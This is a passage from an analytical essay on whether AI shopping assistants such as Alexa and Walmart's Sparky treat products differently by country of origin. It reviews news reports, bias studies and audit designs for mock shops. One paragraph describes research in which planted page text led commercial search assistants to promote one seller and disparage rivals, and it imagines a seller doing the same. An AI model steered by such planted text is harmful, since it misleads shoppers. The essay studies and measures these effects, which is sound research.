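Patrick Coffee, a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*'s Leadership Institute, also reproduced the switch from refusal to answer. If he tried it once, the odds of seeing this pattern by chance fall to 1 in 32. Adams, who writes for the Alliance for American Manufacturing, a partnership of manufacturers and the United Steelworkers union, says her organisation repeated the query too and recorded a video of it. These odds are only a rough guide, because people looking for a pattern may try several times and report the attempt that worked, but chance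 still seems an unlikely explanation.

Steiner says the full report includes instructions for repeating the tests. Amazon can change the assistant at any time, so a failure to reproduce the original result now wouldn't show that it was wrong.

Some accounts say that Walmart's assistant, Sparky, also hid American goods. Adams and a senator's press release in Urban Milwaukee, *Baldwin, Scott Lead Bipartisan Call for Investigation Into Amazon and Walmart*, both say that neither company's chatbot will show "Made in USA" products when asked. Meyer and Harris's abstract attributes the block only to Amazon. In the conversation that PPC Land describes, Sparky declined to judge whether "Made in USA" claims were reliable, which is different from refusing to show the products.

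### Listings that contradict themselves

Meyer and Harris also looked for listings with "Made in USA" in the title or text but another country, or just "imported", in the country-of-origin field. Both assistants could identify the conflict. But according to Callahan (2026), in *Columbia report questions how Amazon, Walmart AI shopping tools*, they kept recommending or displaying some of these products without flagging the problem for shoppers.

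In one case, Amazon itself seems to have wrongly labelled a batch of T-shirts as US-made in a product comparison chart, according to an Alexa response reported by PPC Land. An assistant that used such a chart could recommend an imported shirt to someone who had asked for an American one, even if the model had no bias.

The assistants can plausibly find these contradictions. HotHardware's *Amazon And Walmart AI Ignore 'Made In USA' Retail Fraud, Study Claims* (2026) describes listings with the American claim in bold in the title and the imported origin in the small print of the specifications. A simple program could compare the two fields without a language model. The FTC had also written to both companies in July 2025 about sellers' false "Made in USA" claims, so they didn't need a chatbot to learn of the problem.

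The comparison doesn't show which field is wrong. A seller may have lied in the title, or may have made the product in America and filled in the specifications carelessly. Some fields don't identify the country of origin. A reader commenting on Steiner's article complained about item details that read "made in USA or imported", which is true of any product. In their abstract, Meyer and Harris call the conflicts "potential" misrepresentations, which is more careful than the word "fraud" in many of the headlines.

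They found "dozens" of products they considered fraudulently labelled, worth thousands of dollars in total, and say they could have found more with more time. This suggests that such listings are easy to find, but it doesn't show what share of "Made in USA" claims are false. Someone searching for bad listings could collect 40 of them whether 1% or 30% of the claims were false. Estimating the share would require a random sample of products labelled "Made in USA" and evidence of where each one was really made.

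Coffee gave Sparky a harder task, asking it to assess the claims of American origin for products in a shopping cart. It refused, but after he reworded the request, it sorted the products from "high confidence" to "low confidence/likely not U.S. made". Sparky said it could go by the claims in the title, the brand's reputation and what is normal for that type of product, but couldn't verify the claims. It recommended checking the specifications on each product page.

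An assistant that judges origin claims by what is normal for a type of product will treat some true claims as suspect, such as a claim that a kettle is American when hardly any kettles are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 products are listed as American and 200 of them are not. An assistant that flags 90% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones will issue 180 + 80 = 260 warnings, almost a third of them about products that really are American.

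So the ability to rank claims by plausibility doesn't show that Walmart could safely put automatic warnings on its listings. A warning that the title and the specifications disagree would be much less risky, because it would be true whichever was wrong. Meyer and Harris's complaint about the lack of flags is strongest for these direct contradictions.

### How the companies replied

In July, Amazon said it was "incorrect" to suggest that it intentionally withholds country-of-origin information. It said it tries to tell customers where products are made when manufacturers or sellers supply that information, shows it on product detail pages when available, and is working to improve Alexa's ability to provide it accurately. It also told Callahan that sellers must provide accurate information and comply with the law, that it acts on violations it identifies, and that its AI tools are designed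 to help customers find products that meet their needs.

Senators Tammy Baldwin, a Democrat, and Rick Scott, a Republican, asked the FTC on 17 September to investigate Amazon and Walmart. In reply, an Amazon spokesperson called the accusation of intentional withholding "fundamentally wrong" and said that, "to prioritize accuracy", the company currently directs customers who ask about country of origin to product detail pages (Singh, 2026, *Amazon, Walmart chatbots attract senator ire over ‘made in USA’ label snags*).

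This effectively confirms that Amazon has a rule about origin questions. As stated, the rule applies to every country, so it doesn't explain why Alexa listed Chinese reels. Amazon may have introduced the rule after the tests, or it may already have had the rule in July but applied it unevenly, for example through a filter that recognised "made in the USA" but not "made in China". Asking Alexa for Chinese reels again would show whether Amazon now applies the rule evenly, but nobody appears to have published a retest since September.

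The detail pages are also a poor substitute for an answer. They help a shopper check where a chosen reel was made, but someone who wants an American reel has to open one page after another. If 5% of the reels were American (an invented figure), finding one would take 20 pages on average. Baratta notes that neither shop offers a filter for country of origin.

Walmart didn't respond to the *Wall Street Journal* or to Callahan, and had not replied to Reuters when the agency published its stories. Baratta reports that neither company answered the researchers.

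### Why Alexa might refuse

Meyer and Harris say that Alexa blocks a question. They also write, in a passage that Baratta quotes, that the AI "has been tuned" to keep Chinese goods visible at the expense of American ones. Much of the evidence for this motive comes from the chatbots themselves.

According to Alexa, 40 to 50% of Amazon's active sellers are in China, and a filter for American-made goods would steer shoppers away from them. On why false labels persist, it answered that until the harm to American brands cost Amazon something, "it remains easier to do nothing", according to Inside Retail's *Amazon, Walmart AI detect ‘made in USA’ fraud but do not flag*. Sparky pointed out that the FTC usually enforces the rules against manufacturers, not retailers, and called Walmart's inaction "a business calculation, not a legal justification".

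These explanations are poor evidence of what anyone at Amazon or Walmart decided. A language model asked why a company does something will usually write a plausible reason, and it can do so from public information, such as the fact that many of Amazon's sellers are Chinese. The companies' hidden instructions to their chatbots might include a rule about origin questions, but there is no sign that they include the discussions that led to it.

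Sparky's answers also varied. It gave Meyer and Harris a commercial reason for not flagging suspicious claims, but when Coffee brought up its earlier refusals, it replied that refusing would have been "overly cautious". The questions differed, so both answers could be true, but a model can just as easily produce whichever explanation suits the conversation.

Alexa's remark about Chinese sellers doesn't quite explain the refusal either. According to the senators' letter, Alexa was explaining why Amazon has no "Made in USA" search filter, not why the chatbot turned down a question about reels. The remark also concerns where sellers are located, but an American seller can import reels from China, so hiding American-made goods would protect that seller too.

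A simple check would be to ask a model with no connection to Amazon why Amazon lacks such a filter. If that model also mentioned Chinese sellers, Alexa could have given its answer without inside information. Internal documents, or Amazon's instructions to Alexa, would be far better evidence.

The commercial motive may still exist. Amazon makes money from its sellers, and a retailer has reasons to care about what its assistant recommends that the maker of a general chatbot may not have. Walmart's US chief executive, David Guggina, has said that Sparky's users spend about 35% more per order than other shoppers, although those users may have been going to buy more anyway.

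A filter against unverified legal claims would explain the refusals at least as well. A "Made in USA" claim has to meet a strict legal standard, and Amazon often has only the seller's word that a product meets it. A cautious lawyer might accept sellers making the claim in their own listings but not want Amazon's assistant to repeat it. "Made in China" carries little of this risk, since few sellers would gain by falsely claiming it. If Amazon blocked a specific phrase, that could also explain why "in USA" got through in the tests.

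Asking Alexa for reels "made in Germany" or "not made in China" could help distinguish the two explanations. A filter against legally risky claims of American origin should let Alexa answer both requests. A rule that protects Chinese sellers should block the second request, and perhaps the first as well. Callahan writes that Alexa recommended products made in "other countries". This would favour the legal explanation if those countries included any besides China, but the abstract mentions only China.

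### Rules that override the model's preferences

Whatever the reason for it, the block shows that a model's own preferences may not determine what shoppers see. Let $b$ be the chance that the assistant refuses a question, and $m$ the chance that the model would include a particular reel if it answered. The shopper then sees that reel with probability

$$(1 - b)\,m.$$

Suppose $m$ is 0.6 for an American reel and 0.5 for a Chinese one, so the model slightly prefers American reels. If the assistant refuses 90% of requests for American reels and none for Chinese ones, a shopper who asks for an American reel sees it 6% of the time, while one who asks for a Chinese reel sees it 50% of the time. Researchers who tested only the underlying model would report a 10-point advantage for American reels, but in the shop they would be 44 points behind.

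Amazon's block put American-made products at a disadvantage in an American shop, and it affected the people who had asked for them. Much of the earlier evidence shows a bias in the opposite direction. Many human shoppers prefer domestic goods, and the models in ChoiceEval named American shoe and car brands far more often than foreign ones.

Outsiders see only the final answer, so they can't easily tell a company's rule from a model's preference. Meyer and Harris also found that Amazon and Walmart had gone back on public commitments to document and disclose how their AI tools work. Such documentation might have shown whether Alexa's refusal came from a filter, an instruction to the model or the model's own caution.

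None of this shows whether the assistants favour foreign goods when the shopper doesn't mention a country. The Alliance for American Manufacturing's *Request for Investigation of Online Marketplace AI Shopping Tools* (2026) asks the FTC to find out whether the assistants are more likely to recommend foreign products than comparable American ones. The closest evidence is that when the shopper asked for reels without mentioning a country, the results didn't include the American reels the shopper wanted. But if 5% of the reels on Amazon were American, a list of ten picked without regard to origin would contain no American reels about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). American reels could also be missing because they cost more or have fewer reviews.

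## Possible causes, and the conditions each one predicts

Suppose a label-swap test found that a shopping assistant rates a kettle 0.7 points higher when it is labeled German than when it is labeled Chinese. The remedy would depend on the cause, which can't be determined from that number alone. If the gap reflects an estimate of how long the kettle will last, adding a durability test result to the listing should help. If it reflects the average buyer's tastes, a clearer instruction might be enough. Neither change would remove a rule that the retailer added, like the one that seems to have blocked questions about American-made goods on Amazon.

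At least five causes are plausible, and several could operate at once. They would produce bias under different conditions, so a researcher can tell some of them apart by changing the listing, the user or the model. No label-swap test on a shopping assistant has been published, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which models judged political statements, companies and world leaders.

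### Five candidate causes

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. If "Made in China" often appears near words such as "cheap" or "flimsy", and "Made in Germany" near "solid", the model becomes more likely to produce similar words, and a matching score, when a listing contains those labels. This resembles the halo effect in human shoppers. The associations may also come from text that isn't about products. *Investigating Subtler Biases in LLMs* (Kamruzzaman, Shovon and Kim, 2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models by having them complete sentences that linked people from the 15 richest and 15 poorest countries with traits such as "friendly" or "unfriendly". It also tested for bias about age, looks and education, and found bias in all but a few combinations of model and topic. A model that links Norway with pleasant people might also rate a Norwegian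 kettle well, though this is a guess.

The model could also use the label as evidence about quality. Suppose it puts the average quality of kettles from country $c$ at $\mu_c$, and the listing gives an imperfect indication $s$ of this kettle's own quality. A sensible estimate is a weighted average,

$$\hat{q} = w\,s + (1 - w)\,\mu_c,$$

where $w$ runs from 0 (the listing reveals nothing about quality) to 1 (it settles the question). For two otherwise identical listings, the penalty is then

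$$P = (1 - w)(\mu_{\text{Germany}} - \mu_{\text{China}}).$$

If the model rates German kettles 1 point above Chinese ones on average, and $w$ is the weight it gives to evidence about the individual kettle, a vague listing with $w = 0.3$ produces a penalty of 0.7 points for a Chinese kettle. A laboratory report that raises $w$ to 0.9 cuts the penalty to 0.1. A bare association has no such weight, so if that is the cause, the laboratory report should reduce the penalty much less.

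An assistant may also imitate a buyer without being asked to. Much of the writing about kettles is shoppers' opinions, so the model may answer "Which is better?" as a typical reviewer would. If it takes the user for an American, it might favour an American kettle, much as an ethnocentric American shopper would. Something like this may have happened when Handa and colleagues gave a simulated shopper the persona of Michael, and the shopper objected to a product's Chinese origin. But Michael liked durable things, so the model could equally have been using the origin to guess the product's quality.

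After the first stage of training, developers train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, partly to stop it repeating prejudices. This correction may be larger or smaller than the original bias. If the training text lowered the Chinese kettle's score by 0.7 points and later training raised it by 0.9, the kettle would end up 0.2 points ahead. Later training can also add national preferences. The Chinese government requires domestic models to embed socialist values, as *Made-in China, Thinking in America* notes, though that rule isn't about appliances.

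The last possible cause is text the model receives at the time of use. A retailer's hidden instructions may restrict what the assistant can tell people about origin, and the pages it retrieves may contain praise or criticism of a country's goods. In earlier research that Buecheler and colleagues cite, specially written page content made commercial search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit competing ones. As more sellers used such attacks, recommendation rates fell for all products. A seller of German kettles could presumably try the same by adding a line about unreliable Asian imports to its page.

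The table shows what each cause predicts for the origin penalty. "Brands only" means researchers have tried the change on brand recommendations, without varying where a product was made.

| Change to the test | Associations in training text | Inference about quality | Imitation of a buyer | Later training | Text added at time of use | Tested on products? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the specifications | Mostly stays | Shrinks towards zero | Shrinks as it does for people | Little change | Depends on the text | No |
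| Change the type of product | Follows the country's reputation for that product | Largest where listings reveal least | Follows buyers' tastes | Weakest for well-known stereotypes | Follows the shop's rules and pages | Brands only |
| Change the user's stated country | Little change | Little change | Changes, may reverse | Little change | Changes if the search results do | Brands only |
| Change the user's language | Changes | Changes if the model has learned different facts in that language | Changes | May change | Changes if the search results do | Brands only |
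| Change the developer | Little change if the training text overlaps | Changes if the models have learned different facts | Little change | Changes | Little change if the text is the same | Brands only |
| Use a well-known brand | Shrinks | Shrinks | Follows buyers' tastes | Little change | Depends on the text | Fame only, without a label |

The GPT models' vaccine choices came close to the test with complete specifications, but the published results don't isolate the reaction to origin.

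### Statements by "a person from China"

The University of Zurich finding that models agree less with statements attributed to Chinese authors comes from an experiment that changed only the stated author of a text. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a model from the French company Mistral wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement, from 0 to 100%, under ten conditions. One condition named no author. The others attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from China, France or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models.

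When no author was given, average agreement was usually above 90%. All four models agreed less when the statement supposedly came from "a person from China", and the average fall was largest for the Chinese model, DeepSeek, at 6.2 points. On international politics, one of eight groups of topics, the fall was 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral (which chance could explain) and 2.6 for o3-mini. If the groups were equally large, international politics accounts for about half of DeepSeek's overall fall, since 24.4 / 8 ≈ 3.1.

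The models were given the whole text, so the author's country had few gaps to fill. This is evidence against missing information as the only cause, at least for texts. Germani and Spitale suggest that the models rate a statement by how well it fits the view expected of its supposed author. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China, on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a call for universal public healthcare similarly fell from 95% to 0% when the author was "a person from the USA", because the proposal didn't fit the American system.

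This is closest to the imitation of a buyer, except that the model adopts the author's presumed view instead of the user's. Germani and Spitale don't regard it as xenophobia. They also consider that later training may have rewarded the models for repeating official positions on sensitive subjects. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict low scores for a Chinese author who supports Taiwan.

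The direction of the bias also varied. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed about 1 point more with Chinese authors than with unnamed ones, and 1 to 2 points less with American authors. No bias against Chinese authors was visible on environmental topics.

The fall from 85% to 0% is a very poor guide to what a label would do, because a product doesn't express an opinion that could contradict the ones the model expects Chinese people to hold. The environmental statements may be a better comparison, because China's government doesn't obviously disagree with many of them. Still, a product can conflict with what a model expects of a country. "Made in China" is unsurprising on a €20 kettle, but on a hand-finished one at €400 it might make the model doubt the listing. If so, the penalty should grow with the price.

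In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet, Gemini and DeepSeek score the same economic and security policies, each randomly described as supported by the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. GPT-5 and Claude favoured policies with Western support, whether or not they had to justify their scores. Asking for a short justification reduced Gemini's penalties for Chinese and Russian support but sharply increased DeepSeek's. A label-swap test that asks only for a score could therefore miss a penalty that appears when the assistant explains its verdict, as it normally would to a shopper.

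The justifications often treated Western support as a sign of credibility and Chinese or Russian support as a sign of risks such as surveillance. These worries hardly apply to a steel kettle, but they might apply to a security camera or a kettle with an app. If the same associations affect products, a Chinese label should lower the model's verdict more for connected devices than for simple ones. Other causes could produce the same pattern, because a careful shopper might also want to know about data security, which most listings leave out.

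### Foreign companies that get better forecasts

Models can favor what is foreign to their developers. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) found that ChatGPT 4.1, an American model, was more optimistic about Chinese companies than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Both models predicted share prices and earnings for 4,978 Chinese companies at the end of 2024, about six months after their training data ended, and wrote a short description of each business.

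ChatGPT's price forecasts were on average 2.42 yuan higher than DeepSeek's, a difference of about 12.5% of the average actual price. Its earnings forecasts were also higher, and its descriptions were more positive. This optimism was mistaken, because ChatGPT's forecasts were further from the actual results than DeepSeek's.

Cao and colleagues attribute the gap in price forecasts to bad news that ChatGPT hadn't learned. Over two years, the average company in their sample appeared in 27 articles in Chinese financial media and fewer than two in American financial media. Chinese coverage contained more negative articles than positive ones, while American coverage was slightly positive on balance. To test this explanation, they changed the conditions to see whether the gap would close.

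| Condition | ChatGPT's forecast minus DeepSeek's |
|---|---|
| Original test | 2.42 yuan |
| Questions in Mandarin | 1.52 yuan |
| GPT-5 nano instead of ChatGPT 4.1 | 1.66 yuan |
| Web search switched on | 0.53 yuan |
| Summaries of Chinese news in the prompt | −0.80 yuan (not significantly different from zero) |

Adding the news changed ChatGPT's forecasts but left DeepSeek's about the same, as one would expect if only ChatGPT had been missing that news. The gap was also about 30% smaller for U.S.-listed companies, which get more coverage in English, and there was no significant gap for American companies.

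The same mechanism can make an American model too pessimistic. ChatGPT's forecasts were about 0.7 yuan below DeepSeek's for companies whose good news was confined to Chinese media, and roughly 3 yuan above for companies whose bad news appeared almost only there. Knowing that a company is foreign is therefore not enough to predict the direction of the bias.

These results don't measure an origin penalty, because Cao and colleagues compared how two models assessed the same companies, not how one model assessed two countries. Suppose an American model gave the German kettle 8.1 and the Chinese one 7.4, and a Chinese model gave them 7.7 and 7.0. The American model would score the Chinese kettle higher than the Chinese model would, but the origin penalty would be 0.7 in both.

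Cao and colleagues also tested 100 invented companies with Chinese-sounding names and found no significant difference between the models. They take this as evidence that later training hadn't taught one of the models to react to Chinese names. This evidence is fairly weak, because 100 companies is a small sample and two models with the same prejudice would also have shown no difference. They also argue that the news was missing from ChatGPT's training text, not just poorly learned, because summaries in the prompt would only partly correct a poorly learned fact. That argument is open to doubt too, since a model could give most weight to the text in its prompt.

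The explanation probably applies better to brands than to labels. An American model's training data may include few complaints about an appliance brand that sells mainly in China, which would lead the model to rate the brand too highly. A brand with thousands of English reviews on Amazon is more like the companies with American share listings. The label "Made in China" comes up constantly in English, along with plenty of opinions about it, so missing news is unlikely to make a model too generous to the label itself.

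### Does the developer's nationality matter?

If models had a simple home bias, Chinese models would favour China and French models would favour France. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in March 2025 by asking GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral to rate countries and leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable).

All four models, including DeepSeek, gave Russia and China their lowest ratings, and DeepSeek gave its highest to Taiwan and Japan. Mistral didn't rate the French president, Emmanuel Macron, higher than the other models did. But DeepSeek rated China and its president, Xi Jinping, higher than the Western models did. So the developer's country seems to have affected some ratings without determining the overall ranking.

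Overlapping training text could explain why the rankings are so similar. According to Chang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reported that 46% of the documents in its web data were in English and less than 6% in Chinese. The model's relatively favorable treatment of Xi looks like the result of later training or a hidden instruction. In the reasoning before its answer, it mentioned a need to avoid commenting on his domestic policies, and it then praised his leadership. There is no reason to expect a similar rule for kettles, although a developer could add one.

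Chang and colleagues also found that a model's assigned opinion of a person can affect its judgements of fact. They told DeepSeek and GPT-4o to hold a certain opinion of a leader, then asked how far the models agreed with false stories about that leader. The better the assigned opinion, the more the models agreed with flattering stories, such as one about Vladimir Putin riding bears. If opinions of countries work the same way, a model with a low opinion of China might be less ready to accept that a Chinese kettle "lasts ten years", as German shoppers were with the claims for Dutch tomatoes. Completing the specifications would then reduce the label's effect less than the quality explanation predicts, unless the model treated their source as reliable.

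*Made-in China, Thinking in America* reports that Chinese models' values tilt toward American ones, which fits this pattern. The researchers gave ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys, one about moral principles and the other about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. On the first survey, there was no reliable sign that the Chinese models were closer to Chinese people than the American models were. On the second, the Chinese models tilted less, but the effect of the developer's country was only about a tenth as large as the tilt. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, reduced the tilt only slightly.

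The last result suggests that a one-line persona is an unreliable way to simulate Chinese buyers. It also suggests that changing the user's country might not reverse a penalty even if imitation causes it, because the model may keep imitating an American.

For products, the developer's country appears to matter more. Huang and colleagues found that Chinese models mentioned Chinese brands in 96.8% of answers, compared with 31.2% for models from elsewhere, although some of the questions named the brand. The Chinese models also mentioned Western brands more often than the other models did (81.3% against 72.1%), so the gap looks more like a difference in what the models had learned than a preference for home brands.

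This needn't conflict with DeepSeek's lean towards American brands of running shoes and laptops. Nike is famous in both English and Chinese, so models from either country will probably name it, but a Chinese software company may be well known only in Chinese. The model developer's country should therefore matter most for brands with little international coverage, and least for origin labels, which appear often in every model's training data.

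The language of a question can also change a model's attitude to a country, even when the developer is the same. *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary of research by Waight, Yang and colleagues, reports that text from state-linked media is common in training datasets and that models from Anthropic and OpenAI are more positive about the Chinese government when people ask in Chinese. Fortune (2026) points out that this isn't evidence that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American companies' models.

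A difference between languages may have a cause other than the training text. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports that Chinese models that process images and text followed the state's framing in 18.7% of answers in Chinese and 7.1% in English. Models from other countries also showed a significant language effect. But developers may do less of their later training in some languages than in others, which would also produce differences. If a model rated Chinese kettles higher in Chinese, either explanation could be right. Favourable text about a government may also have no effect on ratings of its country's appliances.

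### The user's country and role

Models often adapt their answers to the user's country. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compares three models' answers with and without the user's country and finds that naming the country made the answers 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations less individualist. Writing in the user's native language moved Claude's answers further in the same direction. The baseline covered only American users, so part of the difference could come from comparing different countries. Still, the results suggest that a test of whether models imitate buyers should vary the stated country and the language separately.

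A user's country can also change how strict a model is in general. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Same Claim, Different Judgment*, asked 22 models whether financial claims were true, with and without a scenario that placed the investor in a particular region. The models tended to get worse at recognising true claims in Asian settings and better in American ones, though the setting affected larger models less.

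The scenarios differed in local regulation, attitudes to risk and market maturity as well as region. A model might reasonably be more cautious in a less regulated market. Also, only 23 of the 144 claims were true, so a few changed answers could shift the results noticeably.

Even a real regional effect of this kind might not alter the origin penalty. If a model takes 0.5 points off every kettle when the user lives in Shanghai, the German kettle falls from 8.1 to 7.6 and the Chinese one from 7.4 to 6.9, so the gap is still 0.7. The gap would change only if the user's location shifted the scores for the two labels by different amounts.

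Liu and colleagues also described investors by ethnicity, religion and role, and for several groups the effect changed direction with the role. Describing the investor as an African Muslim or a Latino Christian, for example, made the models worse at recognizing true claims when the person was a small investor but better when the person owned a company. Chinese identities mostly had a negative effect, and American identities had a positive effect in both roles. An assistant might likewise treat "Made in China" differently when a purchasing manager asks about 500 kettles than when a consumer asks about one. Professional buyers react to origin about as much as consumers do, so a large difference between the assistant's answers to the two would suggest that the model is not copying people accurately.

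### When a famous brand might not help

If the label mainly stands in for missing information, a famous brand should reduce the penalty, because a model can draw on what it has learned about the brand. The trials with skincare brands showed that models give a lot of weight to fame. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models favoured the shares of large companies when the evidence conflicted. But neither experiment included an origin label, so they can't show whether fame makes a model ignore one.

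A brand's reputation could even make the label more damaging. People associate iPhones with Chinese assembly, so "Made in China" on one gives the model no new information. On a kettle from a brand known for German manufacturing, the same label could suggest that the company has started to cut costs. The label can't hurt an invented brand in this way, because the brand has no such reputation.

*Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto, 2024) had models score the same passage about a company's performance with and without the company's name, and took the difference as the bias. A similar test on kettles needs both country labels, because naming the brand may change the two scores by different amounts. If it adds 0.9 points to the listing marked "Made in Germany" and 1.4 to the one marked "Made in China", the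 penalty for the Chinese label falls from 0.7 to 0.2. If it adds 0.9 to the German listing but only 0.6 to the Chinese one, the penalty grows to 1.0, and a test on unknown brands would have understated the effect for that company.

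## How to measure an origin penalty in an online shop

Telling these causes apart requires measuring the penalty reliably under each condition. Researchers have already built mock shops and pricing methods to measure how badges, ratings and sales claims affect shopping models, and an audit of origin labels could reuse most of these tools.

### Matching the listings and swapping the labels

The audit starts with two kettles that a careful buyer would consider equally good. They have the same price, rating, number of reviews, capacity and guarantee, and their descriptions give the same facts in slightly different words. Listing these details also leaves the model less to assume. Both kettles need invented brand names, so that neither name is associated with a country. Chu and Hou screened their invented skincare brands by searching the web for each name, then checking whether the models recognised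 it.

One kettle gets the line "Made in Germany" and the other "Made in China". The model then answers a plain question, such as "A customer wants to buy a kettle. Which of these would you recommend?" The question shouldn't mention origin, because that would suggest that the customer cares about it.

The page showing kettles A and B has four versions, because the Chinese label can be on either kettle and the kettle with that label can come first or second. Running each version equally often prevents position bias and small differences in wording from favouring one country. Buecheler and colleagues used this four-way design to test sales claims.

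Balancing the order spreads position bias evenly between the countries but doesn't remove it. In Buecheler and colleagues' trials, Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option about 97% of the time. Such a model would pick the Chinese kettle in about half of the trials whatever the labels were, and would look fair. An auditor should therefore also report results for each position separately. The problem can be worse with images. When the researchers showed a model two equally priced listings in one picture, it chose the first every time, so a similar test of origin labels could miss even a large penalty.

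The comparison between Germany and China also needs controls.

| Extra line on one kettle | Extra line on the other | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Made in China | Made in Germany | The penalty for the Chinese label relative to the German one |
| Made in China | Made in an invented country | Whether the Chinese label does worse than an unknown foreign one |
| Made in China | An irrelevant fact | The effect of the Chinese label compared with no label |
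| Made in an invented country | An irrelevant fact | The effect of naming any unfamiliar country |
| An irrelevant fact | Nothing | The effect of an extra line of text |
| Made in Germany | Made in Germany | Whether the design is balanced (each kettle should win half the time) |

Suppose the Chinese kettle wins 30% of trials against the German one but 50% against one from the invented country. The model would then seem to favour German goods more than it penalises Chinese ones. If the Chinese kettle won only 30% against both, the bias would be more specific to China.

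A model may identify an invented country as fake and treat the whole listing as unreliable. The auditor can screen several invented names, as Chu and Hou screened brands, and also test a real country with little reputation for making appliances.

Irrelevant facts need testing too, because they can change a model's choice. GPT-4o strongly preferred a product with an added neutral sentence, but Claude Sonnet chose it only 42% of the time. Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each option instead of text, chose headphones with a sentence about an identification code in only 32% of trials, although the rival product also had a filler sentence. Buecheler and colleagues also used a language model to screen for persuasive wording, but it passed a sentence about recyclable packaging that turned out to be worth a price premium. It's safer to use several filler sentences and check that they give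 similar results.

### What two mock shops have measured

Shoppers usually see more than two products, and the listings differ in many ways. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* introduces ACES, a mock shop that shows a model a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and lets it put one in the cart. For each of eight product types, from staplers to washing machines, the researchers generated 500 pages, assigning positions and tags at random and randomly altering prices, ratings and review counts. They then used the models' choices to estimate how much each feature mattered.

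The table converts their results from August 2025 into prices. A positive number is how much more a seller could charge after the change without losing sales, and a negative number is the price cut needed to offset the change. An asterisk marks effects that chance could easily explain.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from the bottom row to the top row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
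| Add an "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 stars | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Double the number of reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| Add a "Sponsored" tag | −8% | −14% | −11% |
| Add an "Only a few remaining" tag | −5%* | −6%* | −15% |

Newer models have since overtaken all three, so the exact values are mainly of historical interest, but they show how badly position could distort an origin audit. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product up a row more than offset doubling its price. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude the two in the middle, and Gemini the two on the right. With eight identical products, Claude would choose the one at the bottom right 4.5% of the time and the one in the second column of the top row about 27%. If the German kettle were in the better place more often, its position could easily account for the whole gap.

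Telling the models to ignore a product's position on the page barely reduced position bias in Claude and GPT-4.1, and only partly reduced it in Gemini. Position also mattered when the models received a structured list of product data instead of a screenshot, so the bias doesn't come only from how they read images. An auditor therefore has to randomise product positions instead of relying on an instruction.

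In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) used their software ABxLab, which sits between an agent and a website and edits each page before the agent reads it. In more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, the agent visited two product pages in separate browser tabs and put one product in the cart. Thirty people also chose from the same pairs.

A higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by more than 30 percentage points in 14 of the models, compared with 5 points for the people. Being cheaper added 15 to 34 points in 13 models. When both products had the same rating, price had a much larger effect on most models' choices, and the cheaper product's advantage reached 93 points for Llama 4 Maverick.

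When the products had equal ratings and prices, 12 models favoured the second product they opened, while GPT-4.1 Nano almost always took the first. Position therefore mattered in both ACES and ABxLab, but the position that helped differed between them, which is another reason to measure the effect in the shop and model under study.

ABxLab also added short messages to one of the products, such as a claim that it was a best seller. On average, these messages had an effect of 8 points on OpenAI's o3 with the original pairs, 19 with equal ratings, and 48 with equal ratings and prices. Origin labels may also have the most effect when the kettles are otherwise identical, so an audit should include pairs with ordinary differences in rating and price.

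ACES varied position, price, rating, review count and three kinds of tag. ABxLab varied order, ratings, prices and ten messages, none of which named a country. Neither project varied origin, but adding it would take little work. ACES could treat the country as another randomly assigned tag, and ABxLab could insert it below the product's title.

The format of the label may affect the result. With Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge would raise a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 24% in a screenshot and to 58% in a structured list. An audit should put the country where the assistant normally finds it, such as the title, the description or a data field, and test more than one place if the shop uses several.

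### Putting a price on the label

A choice rate alone can make effects of very different sizes look similar. With GPT-4o, six of the conditions Buecheler and colleagues tested won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% for "Only a few left in stock" to 21.4% for a claim that more than 100,000 customers had chosen the product.

One label can win fewer choices than another at equal prices and still be worth a larger share of the price. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" describe the same fact. In a comparison of the two at equal prices, the positive version won only 72% of choices, fewer than the stock warning, yet it was worth more, at 22.3% of the price.

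Their price increases, which went up to 26%, can't measure the effect of a label that makes a product less likely to be chosen. If the model already picks the Chinese kettle less than half the time at equal prices, raising the kettle's price only lowers that share further, so it never crosses 50%. The researchers had this problem with Claude Sonnet, which chose the product with the stock warning only 19% of the time. They could conclude only that the warning was worth zero or less.

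An origin audit therefore has to make the labelled product cheaper. In this invented example, the German kettle always costs €49.

| Discount on the Chinese kettle | Price of the Chinese kettle | Trials in which the model chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | €49.00 | 30% |
| 5% | €46.55 | 42% |
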